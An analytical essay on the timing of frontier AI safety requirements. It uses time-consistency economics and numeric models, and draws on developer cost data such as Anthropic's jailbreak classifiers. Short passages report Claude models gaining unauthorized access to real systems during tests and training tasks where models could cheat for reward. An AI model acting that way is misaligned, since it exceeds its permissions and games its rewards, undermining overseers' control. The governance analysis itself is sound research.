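# Regulatory commitment and information asymmetry in setting frontier AI safety requirements

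## Who moves first, and who knows what

Governments have begun to write safety requirements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A safety requirement here means a minimum level of safety that a regulator sets and a developer must reach. The regulator must choose whether to set it before developers have spent money on making their systems safe and testing them, or afterwards, when it can examine the results. This choice is hard because developers adjust their behavior to the timing and know things about their own costs that the regulator does not. Economists have studied this kind of choice for about fifty years, mostly in connection with taxes, inflation and pollution.

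US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet government safety standards and allow the Commerce Secretary to block a release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Illinois has already passed a law with a similar delay, requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

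The official who fills in the details of a law like this must decide this year which tests for dangerous capabilities a developer will owe in two years, who will run them, and what results will count as proof of safety. A sensible decision depends on how much of a burden that proof will be. If the developer's work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) goes well, a demanding standard may add very little burden, but if the work goes badly, the same standard could keep a useful product off the market for a year. The developer has a fair idea which outcome is more likely, while the official has at best a rough sense of the odds.

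### The two orders of moves

The official can act before the developer or after it. Under **commitment**, the regulator fixes the requirement before developers invest and does not change it afterwards:

1. The regulator sets the requirement.
2. The developer decides whether to make a safety investment, meaning up-front spending on alignment and evaluation methods that makes later safety cheaper or better proven.
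3. The developer complies with the requirement.

If the regulator waits, the opening two steps change places:

1. The developer decides whether to make the safety investment.
2. The regulator looks at what the developer has done and sets the requirement.
3. The developer complies with the requirement.

Economists call the requirement a regulator sets after waiting a **time-consistent policy**, meaning one the regulator still finds best when the time comes to apply it. The regulator has no reason to go back on such a policy, but the policy can leave everyone worse off than a promise would have.

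Announcing a requirement early does not commit a regulator to it if everyone expects the regulator to give way. *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy* (Dijkstra, 2002) describes how the Dutch government gave Schiphol airport an annual noise quota in the 1990s. The airport scheduled so many flights that it had used up the quota by October. Enforcing the limit would have meant closing the airport for the rest of the year, which was not a credible threat, and the government tolerated the violation. A developer whose non-compliant model already runs inside hospitals and banks might put an AI regulator in a similar position. The regulator would have announced its requirement first, but in practice it would be setting the requirement after the developer had acted.

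### Why a promise can stop being the best choice

The difficulty is easiest to see with patents. Suppose a company has spent years developing a drug. Once the drug exists, the patent looks wasteful because it lets the company charge a monopoly price, and some patients go without pills that cost almost nothing to make. A government that considered only the present situation would cancel the patent, but a company that expected this would not have developed the drug.

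The example comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which made the problem famous among economists. They pointed out that nearly everyone would set patent policy by asking how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly, rather than by asking what is best once the invention exists. They argued that governments make the patent-canceling mistake elsewhere without noticing it. They suspected, for example, that investors were avoiding new sources of oil because they expected price controls later.

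Their general argument needs only two periods. Call what firms do in the first period x₁, the policy of the second period π₂, and the welfare of society S. A policymaker who chooses π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given and asks how π₂ affects welfare from there on. A policymaker who chooses π₂ at the outset has an additional term to count:

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S)

In the AI case, x₁ is the safety investment and π₂ is the requirement. The additional term is the change in investment caused by an expected requirement, multiplied by the value of that investment to society. By the second period, the developer has already decided whether to invest, so the regulator can no longer change x₁ and the term drops out. The two policymakers will therefore generally choose differently. Kydland and Prescott showed that the later choice is optimal only if one of the two factors is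 zero, meaning that either firms ignore future policy when they decide or their early decisions don't affect welfare.

*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, explains that this problem arises even when the government wants exactly what its citizens want and no unforeseen shock occurs. Rational people forecast what the government will later find best, and an announcement that differs from the forecast does not persuade them.

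The official with the two-year deadline can be tempted either to relax the requirement she promised or to tighten it. If she promises a strict requirement and the developer fails to invest, meeting it in two years will be ruinously expensive, and relaxing it will look reasonable. If she promises a moderate requirement and the developer invests heavily, a strict one will be cheap to meet, and tightening will look just as reasonable. A developer that expects either change has less reason to invest.

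Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, and that institutions should make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. One of their suggestions was for Congress to legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. It is interesting to set this beside the SAFE AI Act draft, which has emergency halting orders available almost at once and most other measures after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI. So a delay that economists once proposed as a way of making promises firm looks, in this field, like a way of making them stale. (The draft's delay would also tie the hands of later regulators only if amendments had to wait as long as the original rules.)

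Another reason the 1977 argument does not settle the matter is that there are only a few frontier developers, and what one does may well change the requirement it faces. In most of macroeconomics, each household or firm is too small to change government policy by its own behavior. As Dijkstra explains, a government dealing with such small actors cannot lose by committing, since it could always commit to the policy it would have chosen later. But for a single large firm, Dijkstra found cases in which waiting gives the better result even when the government knows everything about the firm's costs. His cases involve a tax and an all-or-nothing investment, so they do not carry over directly to a required level of safety, but they show that committing early is not always best.

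### What early and late requirements cost

So far the analysis has left out the regulator's ignorance. Including it requires a few more terms, which follow D'Amato and Dijkstra's set-up for a polluting firm in *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*.

A developer's **fixed cost** is the one-off cost of its safety investment. Its **running cost** is the continuing cost of each level of safety after that investment. The new methods will be cheaper for some developers to use than for others, and a developer's **cost type** is whether its running cost is low or high. This type is the developer's **private cost information**, because the developer knows it and the regulator knows only the probability of each type.

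**Social cost** is the developer's cost plus the expected harm that remains. The regulator wants to minimize it, which means raising safety until a further increase would cost more than the harm it prevents. The **first best** is the outcome a regulator could reach if it knew every developer's costs and could direct their investment.

An example with invented figures shows how these fit together. Suppose a requirement can be either moderate, with expected harm of $80 million, or strict, with expected harm of $30 million. The safety investment has a fixed cost of $5 million, and high-cost and low-cost types are equally likely. The table gives running costs and then social costs, including the fixed cost, in millions of dollars.

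| Developer | Running cost, moderate | Running cost, strict | Social cost, moderate | Social cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not invested | 40 | 130 | 120 | 160 |
| Has invested, high-cost type | 30 | 90 | 115 | 125 |
| Has invested, low-cost type | 20 | 50 | 105 | 85 |

In the first-best outcome, both types of developer invest, and the regulator requires the strict level from a low-cost developer and the moderate level from a high-cost one. Social cost is then 85 with a low-cost developer and 115 with a high-cost one, an average of 100.

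A regulator that commits has to pick one level for both types of developer, and the strict level is the better choice. Either type will invest to meet it, since complying without the investment would cost 130. Average social cost is then 105. The extra 5 results from poor information, because half the time the regulator demands more safety from a high-cost developer than it is worth.

Now suppose the regulator waits and, generously, that by then it can see exactly which type of developer it faces. A low-cost developer expects that if it invests, the regulator will require the strict level, and it will pay 55 in all. If it does not invest, the strict level would cost society 160 and the moderate level 120, so the regulator will require the moderate level, which costs the developer only 40. The low-cost developer therefore does not invest. A high-cost developer does invest, because the regulator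 will require the moderate level either way and the investment saves it money. Average social cost is 117.5, which is higher than under commitment even though the regulator knows more.

The ranking reverses if the low-cost developer would invest in any case, perhaps because its customers insist on reliable systems. Waiting then doesn't reduce investment, and the regulator sets the right requirement for each type. Average social cost under waiting falls to 100, the first best, while under commitment it stays at 105.

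Setting a requirement early protects developers' incentive to invest, but the regulator has to rely on poor information. Waiting can give the regulator better information, but developers change their behavior in anticipation of the requirement. Whether acting early or waiting does more harm depends on how wrong the early requirement is likely to be and how much developers' investment depends on the requirement they expect. Both are hard to estimate for frontier AI.

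### Unknown costs and unknown harms

The figures above depend on expected harm being known, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI. Tam notes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks remain uncertain. This uncertainty differs in kind from the regulator's uncertainty about costs. Someone knows what safety costs, though they may gain by misrepresenting it, but there may be nobody who knows how much harm a system could do.

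Economists have usually modeled uncertainty about damage and uncertainty about costs separately. D'Amato and Dijkstra describe a 1991 model by Arun Malik in which the damage from pollution becomes known only in the second period. Waiting lets the regulator set the quota with full knowledge, but the firm underinvests to get a more lenient one. The regulator therefore faces the same dilemma under either kind of uncertainty. However, information about damage arrives with time in Malik's model, whatever the firm does, whereas a regulator who waits to learn about costs learns largely from the firm's own conduct, which the firm can adjust.

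In AI the two are hard to separate. Developers do not know how much harm their systems will cause, but they run many of the tests that help estimate it, and safety investment as defined above includes spending on evaluation. If a developer spends less on evaluation because a requirement may come late, some of the evidence the regulator was waiting for will never be produced. The developer may also come to know more about the harms than the regulator does, which would create a second problem of private information.

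In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which premature rules may entrench ineffective policies and delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see the law as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence, with companies disclosing their practices and government bodies checking the claims. Their description leaves out a drawback of delay that follows from the economic argument. Even if no accident happens while the regulator waits, developers may invest less than they would have under a firm promise.

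How far the economic models apply to AI is an open question. Economists built the closest ones for pollution control. D'Amato and Dijkstra give the example of a large polluter by a small lake. In their model, everyone knows how much damage each unit of pollution does, a limit on emissions translates directly into an amount of clean-up, and the firm complies. There is no comparable measure of an AI system's safety, and a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a model has met its requirement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is about AI but makes its own simplifications. It treats regulation as a minimum level and assumes an audit procedure, backed by large fines, that leaves incentives to invest unchanged. Whether a conclusion about polluters also holds for AI developers therefore has to be argued case by case, starting with what the developers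 know about their costs.

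## What developers know about the cost of safety that regulators do not

The regulator in the economic models knows which costs to count, but not whether a developer's running cost is high or low. In practice, a developer pays for safety in several ways. It hires researchers and gives them computing power. It runs extra computation alongside a model once customers are using it, and it loses business when its safeguards refuse requests they should have allowed. It may release a model later than planned. It also pays for evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Research is mostly a fixed cost, the extra computation and refusals are running costs, and the costs of delay and evaluation recur with each new model.

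Outsiders can see some of these costs more easily than others:

| Cost | What the developer can see | What a regulator can see without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff and computing power | Payroll and computing records, as it spends | Almost nothing |
| Extra computation at run time | An estimate before launch, exact records afterwards | Almost nothing |
| Useful requests refused | The refusal rate, and some idea of which customers leave | Single refusals, after launch, by sending test requests |
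| Delayed release | The planned date and the revenue it expected | The actual release date |
| Evaluations | Its own bills and staff time | The share that outside testers bear, once they have run the tests |

### The running cost of a safeguard

Some of the best-documented figures concern Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced in early 2025. These are smaller AI systems that read the exchange between a user and the main model and block it if it turns to topics such as making chemical weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a model to ignore its safety training.

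Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype was very hard to break but refused about 44 percent of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was not much use as a product. Their improved version blocked over 95 percent of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It also added an estimated 23.7 percent to the cost of computation. Sharma and colleagues calculated that figure by applying estimated costs per unit of text to a random sample of real queries, and they assumed an efficient implementation.

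A year later the figures were much lower. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which was harder to fool but used about 50 percent more computation than the earlier system. They then put a lighter classifier in front of it, so that only about a tenth of traffic reached the heavier one. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Finally they added probes, simple detectors that reuse calculations the main model has already made. The finished system used less than a fortieth as much computation as the heavier classifier on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the share of harmless requests refused at 0.05 percent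 over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The comparison with 2025 is loose, because the overhead is measured relative to the main model, and the main models differ. Still, a regulator who had assumed a 23.7 percent overhead for this kind of protection would have been wrong by a factor of about twenty within a year. Anthropic had a better idea of where the overhead was heading, because it was trying to reduce both figures, as it said in the 2025 announcement, and knew how that work was going. That work is also a good example of a safety investment.

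But the cost of safety can rise again as models become more capable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. When it redeployed the model, Anthropic explained that it had made the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, much larger than in any earlier launch. The company could already run classifiers cheaply, but it thought misuse of the new model could be catastrophic and was willing to refuse many more requests.

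The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on the range of forbidden material. When Sharma and colleagues wrote rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, their improved system wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, compared with the rise of 0.38 percentage points when the rules covered chemical weapons alone. A regulator cannot look up one rate for all classifiers, because it varies with the model, the list of dangers and the degree of caution, and in most cases only the developer can measure it.

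Refusals are the easiest of these costs for an outsider to check because users notice them, but a developer can choose instead to make a model less helpful without telling users. The programmer Simon Willison described an outcry over a policy of this kind, under which Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologized and made the intervention visible.

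### Research, delay and evaluation

Outsiders know less than developers about the resources safety research uses, which include researchers' time as well as wages. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is what holds alignment back, so staffing one safety project may mean dropping another.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes tradeoffs like this in unusual detail. In an effort that began in April, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished this work by early summer. Also in April, it froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model earns rewards during training. It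 flagged over 10 percent of the environments for faults, including tasks where a model could earn the reward by cheating. That summer, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models until it had new protections in place.

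The post contains no monetary figures. Multiplying 150 engineers by a salary would leave out the features they did not build and any delay to the next model, which are probably the larger part of the cost. Even Anthropic can only estimate what a delay costs it, because that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. It is also unclear how much of the total should be attributed to safety, because any software company has to pay for security and reliability.

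The account suggests that a developer's own choices partly determine its cost type. Anthropic says it had been producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some of the clean-up dealt with messy code that had accumulated over time. A developer that had built more carefully might have had less to repair. The account came out at least four months after the freeze began, which would have been too late for a regulator setting a requirement in May.

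There are a few figures for the cost of evaluation. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders a total of $95,000 to try to break their prototype. They estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on this, or roughly $20 an hour. This is low for skilled work, mainly because the program paid for successful attacks and most attempts failed. The total also excludes the cost of the staff who designed the test and graded the results. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has asked outside testers to use sealed computing environments, to check before each exercise that a model cannot escape, and to monitor every run as it happens. These precautions will make some evaluations more expensive, and the testers will bear part of the expense, so they will learn more about what evaluations cost.

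### When AI systems do the research

The cost of research may be changing quickly, because AI systems have started to do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour.

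The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. The $4 covers only the use of the Claude model, not the training hardware or the people who chose the benchmarks. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000, including training expenses, on 800 hours of agent research, or $22 an hour, which is still far below what a researcher earns.

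Anthropic also reports a trial closer to production. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap between an early version of Opus 4.8 and a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through the company's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. However, the score covers only the ten faults, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

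These results concern faults that a benchmark can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automating them could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. If so, the cost of fixing measurable faults could fall sharply while the cost of other safety work stays the same. A developer can judge from its own projects how much of its remaining work is measurable, but a regulator would find this very hard. The regulator would also have to allow for differences between companies, since a developer with a strong unreleased model can use it for research before anyone else has access.

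### Which way a developer would shade its figures

Developers have reasons to misstate their safety costs when a regulator asks about them. If the regulator is about to set a requirement for a single developer, the obvious temptation is to overstate. Suppose again that a low-cost developer, having invested, would pay $50 million to meet a strict requirement and $20 million to meet a moderate one, and that the regulator demands the strict level only from developers it believes to be low-cost. A low-cost developer saves $30 million by passing as high-cost. A high-cost developer gains nothing from understating its costs, because it would then have to meet the strict level at a cost of $90 million.

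A developer with rivals may prefer to make safety look cheap. If the regulator sets one requirement for the whole industry, moving from moderate to strict costs the low-cost developer an extra $30 million and a high-cost rival an extra $60 million. The low-cost developer might tell the regulator that everyone can afford the strict level, provided that enough of the rival's customers would then switch. Developers may also want to play down the cost of safety to customers, who want safeguards that do not get in their way, and to investors, who want to hear that safety will not delay the next product. The 1 percent figure for the new classifiers is an engineering result that is also good advertising, though there is no sign that Anthropic misstated it.

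A regulator cannot correct for bias by taking a fixed percentage off every estimate, because the direction of the bias depends on the developer's market position and on whom it is trying to persuade. A developer can also bias an estimate without lying. It can defensibly count the 150 reassigned engineers as either a cost of safety or ordinary maintenance, and it can defensibly quote the refusal rate of either a cautious prototype or a finished product.

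A developer can also avoid learning things it would rather not report. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a perverse incentive not to investigate those properties. They were writing about capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to costs. A developer has little reason to find out how cheaply it could meet a safety requirement if it expects a low cost estimate to lead to a stricter one.

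### Why publication does not close the gap

Anthropic has published more than it had to, but a regulator that read all of it would still not know what safety costs. The company chooses what to measure and release. It has reported the run-time overhead of its classifiers to a tenth of a percent but has published nothing about what the April freeze cost. Some disclosures are too coarse to use. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic named biology among the categories in which its classifiers are least often wrong, without giving the error rates. A regulator also cannot convert a 1 percent overhead into dollars without knowing what it costs to run Claude.

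Published figures can also mislead readers about how widely a safeguard operates. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a passage in the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors. Even if the overhead and refusal rates Anthropic had measured on customer traffic were accurate, they would not have shown readers that contractor traffic lacked this protection.

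Nearly all of these numbers come from one company, and the others' silence is hard to interpret. It might mean their costs are high. But competition policy sometimes treats cost structures as sensitive commercial information, as Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, so a low-cost developer may also have good reasons not to disclose its costs.

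Developers cannot yet measure the costs that matter most for a requirement taking effect in two years, because those costs do not exist yet. Anthropic wrote after the summer's incidents that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. A company that did not know it had a problem could not have budgeted for fixing it. Developers still know more than regulators about future costs, because they see early results and know what they plan to build, but their advantage is smaller than for costs they have already paid.

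### What governance researchers propose

One response is to require the developer to show that its system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends using safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer assesses it, and everyone treats the system as unsafe unless the argument succeeds. This suits a regulator who knows little about costs, because the developer can choose its cheapest way of reaching the goal without the regulator having to know which one that is.

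Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases have drawn criticism for giving false assurance, that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, and that both the methods and the capacity to review them are immature for frontier AI. Even a perfect safety case would not fully solve the cost problem, because someone would still have to decide how safe is safe enough. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a system passes if its yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The right threshold depends partly on the cost of meeting it, which the developer knows more about than the regulator does.

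Another response is to design early regulation primarily so that the government learns from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. They would regulate companies rather than individual models, such as any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A regulator could then look at a developer's security, staffing and testing as a whole, and many of the costs of safety arise in these areas. Belfield lists what developers could tell governments before training a model, including the computing power they expect to use, the risks they expect, and the time and resources they will give evaluators. He argues the burden would be small because companies already have this information.

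The difficulty is that developers would supply the information that decides how strictly the government treats them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public depends on large developers for its understanding of AI risk, and expect this to continue even with strong regulation and independent auditors. A government would learn from Belfield's list how much effort a developer plans to put into evaluation, but not how much a higher level of safety would cost. A spending threshold could also miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply, whose costs might be the most surprising.

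Governments can also build their own expertise. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They recommend that policymakers start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, urgently build regulatory capacity, and move toward specific rules as they learn. Some of this capacity exists. Anthropic has described how technical teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards and helped improve them.

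This kind of expertise is scarce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not expect governments to have much of it soon. It also helps governments learn about some costs more than others. A government team that runs an evaluation learns what the evaluation costs, but not how much revenue the developer would lose by releasing a model three months late. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that starting with principles gives developers less certainty than rules do, but they assume that frontier developers can cope with this. However, a developer that knows only that its systems must be "safe and secure" is in much the same position as one facing a regulator who waits.

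## One developer: fixing the requirement first or waiting

If the regulator waits to set the requirement until a developer has invested, the developer has to guess what the requirement will be. D'Amato and Dijkstra (2017) modeled how a single polluting firm makes that guess and how a regulator should allow for it.

Two recent models of AI regulation leave out timing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer et al., 2025) applies a minimum safety level to a general-purpose developer and to the specialist firms that adapt its model, and the firms learn this minimum before anyone invests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also takes the minimum as given, and it deals with everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice rather than catastrophes. Both assume a regulator that has in effect already committed, so neither can show what waiting would change,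 and the pollution model is the better guide to that question.

### The model in AI terms

An emission quota in D'Amato and Dijkstra's model amounts to a minimum level of clean-up, or abatement. The parts of the model translate as follows:

| Pollution model | Frontier AI | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement | Safety level of the developer's systems | s |
| Emission quota | Safety requirement | the lowest s the regulator allows |
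| Cleaner technology | Safety investment | fixed cost F |
| Cost of abatement with the old technology | Running cost without the investment | C(s) |
| Cost of abatement with the cleaner technology | Running cost after the investment | θC(s) |
| Environmental damage | Expected harm that remains | D(s) |

The number θ (theta) is the developer's cost type, written h for high-cost and l for low-cost. After investing, a developer with θ = 0.6 pays 60 percent of what the same level of safety would otherwise have cost. Both h and l are below 1, so the investment cuts running costs for either type. The regulator knows C, D and F exactly, and knows the probability p that the developer is high-cost.

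Each further step up in safety costs more than the last one and prevents less harm. Social cost for a developer that has invested is

F + θC(s) + D(s)

and it is lowest at the level where one more step would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevents. A low-cost developer should therefore reach a higher level than a high-cost one. A developer that has not invested, for which θ = 1 and there is no fixed cost, should reach a lower level than either.

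A regulator that commits works out how each type would respond to each possible requirement and picks the best one.

A regulator that waits can see whether the developer has invested but not which type it is, so it has to form a belief about the probability that a developer that has invested is high-cost. D'Amato and Dijkstra look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the developer minimizes its cost given the requirement it expects, the regulator sets the best requirement given its belief, and the belief is correct given how each type behaves. For example, if both types would invest, the regulator learns nothing about the developer's type from seeing an investment and must still put the chance of a high-cost developer at p. If only a low-cost developer would invest, the regulator must conclude that any developer that invests is low-cost.

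To check the results with an example, let the safety level s run from 0 to 1, with C(s) = ½s² and D(s) = ½(1 − s)². The developer's type θ is either 0.6 (high-cost) or 0.2 (low-cost), with equal probability. Raising safety slightly then costs θs per unit and prevents harm of 1 − s per unit, so the best level for a developer of known type is 1/(1 + θ). The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the numbers matter.

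| Developer | Best safety level | Running cost | Remaining harm | Total, before F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not invested | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Has invested, high-cost type | 0.625 | 0.117 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Has invested, low-cost type | 0.833 | 0.069 | 0.014 | 0.083 |

The investment is worth 0.0625 to society if the developer is high-cost and 0.167 if it is low-cost. D'Amato and Dijkstra assume that investing is worthwhile whichever type the developer is, so F is below 0.0625 in this example. In the first best, both types then invest, each reaches its own best level, and the average social cost is 0.135 plus F.

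### If the regulator knew the costs

If the regulator could see the developer's type, committing would work perfectly. According to D'Amato and Dijkstra, a 2001 working paper by Gregory Amacher and Arun Malik showed that an emission quota set in advance always leads to the first best when the regulator has perfect information.

Suppose the regulator knows that the developer is high-cost and requires a level of 0.625. Meeting this costs the developer 0.117 plus F if it invests and 0.195 if it doesn't, so it invests whenever F is below 0.078. This includes every case in which the investment is worth making for society, which requires F to be below 0.0625. If F were above 0.0625, the regulator would require only 0.5. The investment would then save the developer just 0.05, less than F, so it would decline.

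This result does not depend on the particular numbers, because a fixed requirement also fixes the remaining harm. The investment then affects only the developer's own costs, so a developer that minimizes its own costs also minimizes the cost to society. Dijkstra gives the same explanation for his model, in which a firm invests in production capacity and the regulator limits its output.

Waiting does worse than this even with full information. A high-cost developer that has not invested faces a requirement of 0.5, which costs it 0.125. If it invests, the regulator raises the requirement to 0.625, which costs it 0.117 plus F. The stricter requirement cancels almost all of the saving from investing, so the developer invests only if F is below 0.008.

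Whether waiting leads to too much or too little investment depends on what the firm is investing in. In Dijkstra's model, the firm invests too much, because extra capacity increases what it gains from each additional unit of output, and the regulator then allows it to produce more. A frontier developer invests in both safety methods and its product. If it expects the requirement to come late, it may spend too little on safety methods while it builds up a valuable product that the regulator will hesitate to restrict.

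Dijkstra also shows that a single large firm's influence over later policy is not enough to make waiting better than committing. Commitment must also fall short of the first best, but it reaches the first best when the regulator requires a level of safety and knows the firm's costs. With a tax, waiting can be better even when costs are known, as Amacher and Malik (2002) also found in *Pollution Taxes When Firms Choose Technologies*. When only the firm knows its costs, a committed regulator can no longer reach the first best, so waiting could be better.

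### Committing without knowing the type

A committed regulator that cannot see the type has to set one level for both. Since both types will reach the same level, the same harm will remain in either case, and the type affects only the running cost. The regulator can therefore act as if it faced a single developer with the average cost type:

m = ph + (1 − p)l

Here m is 0.4, and the best level for a developer of that type is 1/1.4, or about 0.714. That level is too strict for a high-cost developer and too lenient for a low-cost one.

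Both types invest. Meeting the 0.714 requirement without the investment would cost either type 0.255. With it, the running cost is 0.153 for the high-cost type and 0.051 for the low-cost type. The investment therefore saves them 0.102 and 0.204 respectively, which is more than F for any F below 0.0625. The average social cost is 0.143 plus F. D'Amato and Dijkstra prove in general that whenever the investment is worthwhile for both types, the requirement that suits the average type is strict enough to make both invest.

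A high-cost developer has a stronger incentive to invest when the regulator does not know its type. The requirement is then stricter than the 0.625 the regulator would set if it knew, so investing saves the developer 0.102 rather than 0.078.

The regulator couldn't plan for only a low-cost developer to invest in this example. The best single level for that plan would be 0.625, and a high-cost developer facing that requirement would invest too. Even if the plan worked, the average social cost would be 0.188 plus half of F, which is higher than 0.143 plus F for every F in the range.

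The regulator has no reason to break its promise to a developer that makes the investment both types would have made. It learns nothing about the developer's type from that investment, so 0.714 is still the best level it can choose.

If a developer has not invested, the regulator is tempted to relax the requirement. Holding the developer to 0.714 would leave society with a loss of 0.296, while relaxing the requirement to 0.5 would reduce the loss to 0.250. A regulator that considered only the immediate loss would relax it, and a developer that foresaw this would act as if the regulator had waited to set the requirement. The result therefore depends on developers believing the regulator's threat to enforce 0.714. As long as they do, the regulator never has to carry it out. The Dutch government faced this choice with Schiphol and relaxed its requirement.

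### Waiting to see whether the developer invests

Suppose instead that the regulator waits. If the developer has not invested, the regulator requires 0.5, and the developer pays 0.125. Its type makes no difference, because it is still using the old methods. If the developer has invested, the requirement depends on the regulator's beliefs. It is 0.714 if the regulator thinks both types would have invested, and 0.833 if it thinks only a low-cost developer would have.

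A high-cost developer would pay 0.153 to meet even the more lenient of these requirements, before counting the fixed cost, compared with 0.125 if it does nothing. It would turn down the new methods even if they were free, because adopting them would bring a requirement that costs it more than the methods save.

The regulator can work this out too, so it concludes that any developer that invests is low-cost, and it sets the requirement at 0.833. Meeting that level costs a low-cost developer 0.069 plus F. It invests if this total is less than 0.125, so F must be below 0.056. If F is higher, neither type invests. D'Amato and Dijkstra assume that in that case the regulator would infer from an unexpected investment that the developer is low-cost, which is reasonable because a high-cost developer could never gain by investing.

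The dollar example in the opening section had the opposite pattern, with the low-cost developer holding back and the high-cost developer investing. The regulator in that example could see whether the developer was low-cost or high-cost, so a high-cost developer could invest without being mistaken for a low-cost one. The regulator also had only two levels to choose from, so the high-cost developer faced the moderate level whether or not it invested. Here the regulator can fine-tune the requirement, and it sees the developer's investment but not its type.

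Knowing the developer's cost type would not help the regulator much in this example. As the known-cost case showed, a high-cost developer would then invest only if F is below 0.008. Most of the damage comes from the developer's expectation that investing will make the requirement stricter, and it expects this whether or not the regulator knows its costs.

### What the decision to invest reveals

The usual argument for waiting is that the regulator will learn something, but in this model it can learn only from whether the developer invests. If both types invest, as they should, the regulator learns nothing about the developer's type and sets the requirement at 0.714, the same as under commitment. It also learns nothing if neither type invests. It learns the type only when a low-cost developer would invest and a high-cost one would not.

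In that case the information helps only with the low-cost developer. The regulator can require 0.833 of that developer instead of 0.714, which lowers social cost by 0.009. The high-cost developer also reveals its type by not investing, but the regulator can do little with this knowledge because it is too late to get that developer to invest, which is what the regulator wanted.

A regulator who waits can learn more from many firms than from one. D'Amato and Dijkstra (2015), in *Technology choice and environmental regulation under asymmetric information*, found that such a regulator can infer the costs of a whole industry of small firms and reach the first best. With one developer, the regulator has only a single yes-or-no decision to learn from.

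A regulator of frontier AI would see more than a yes or no, because it could ask for a developer's accounts, test results and research plans. But a developer has less reason to produce good results if it expects them to lead to a stricter requirement.

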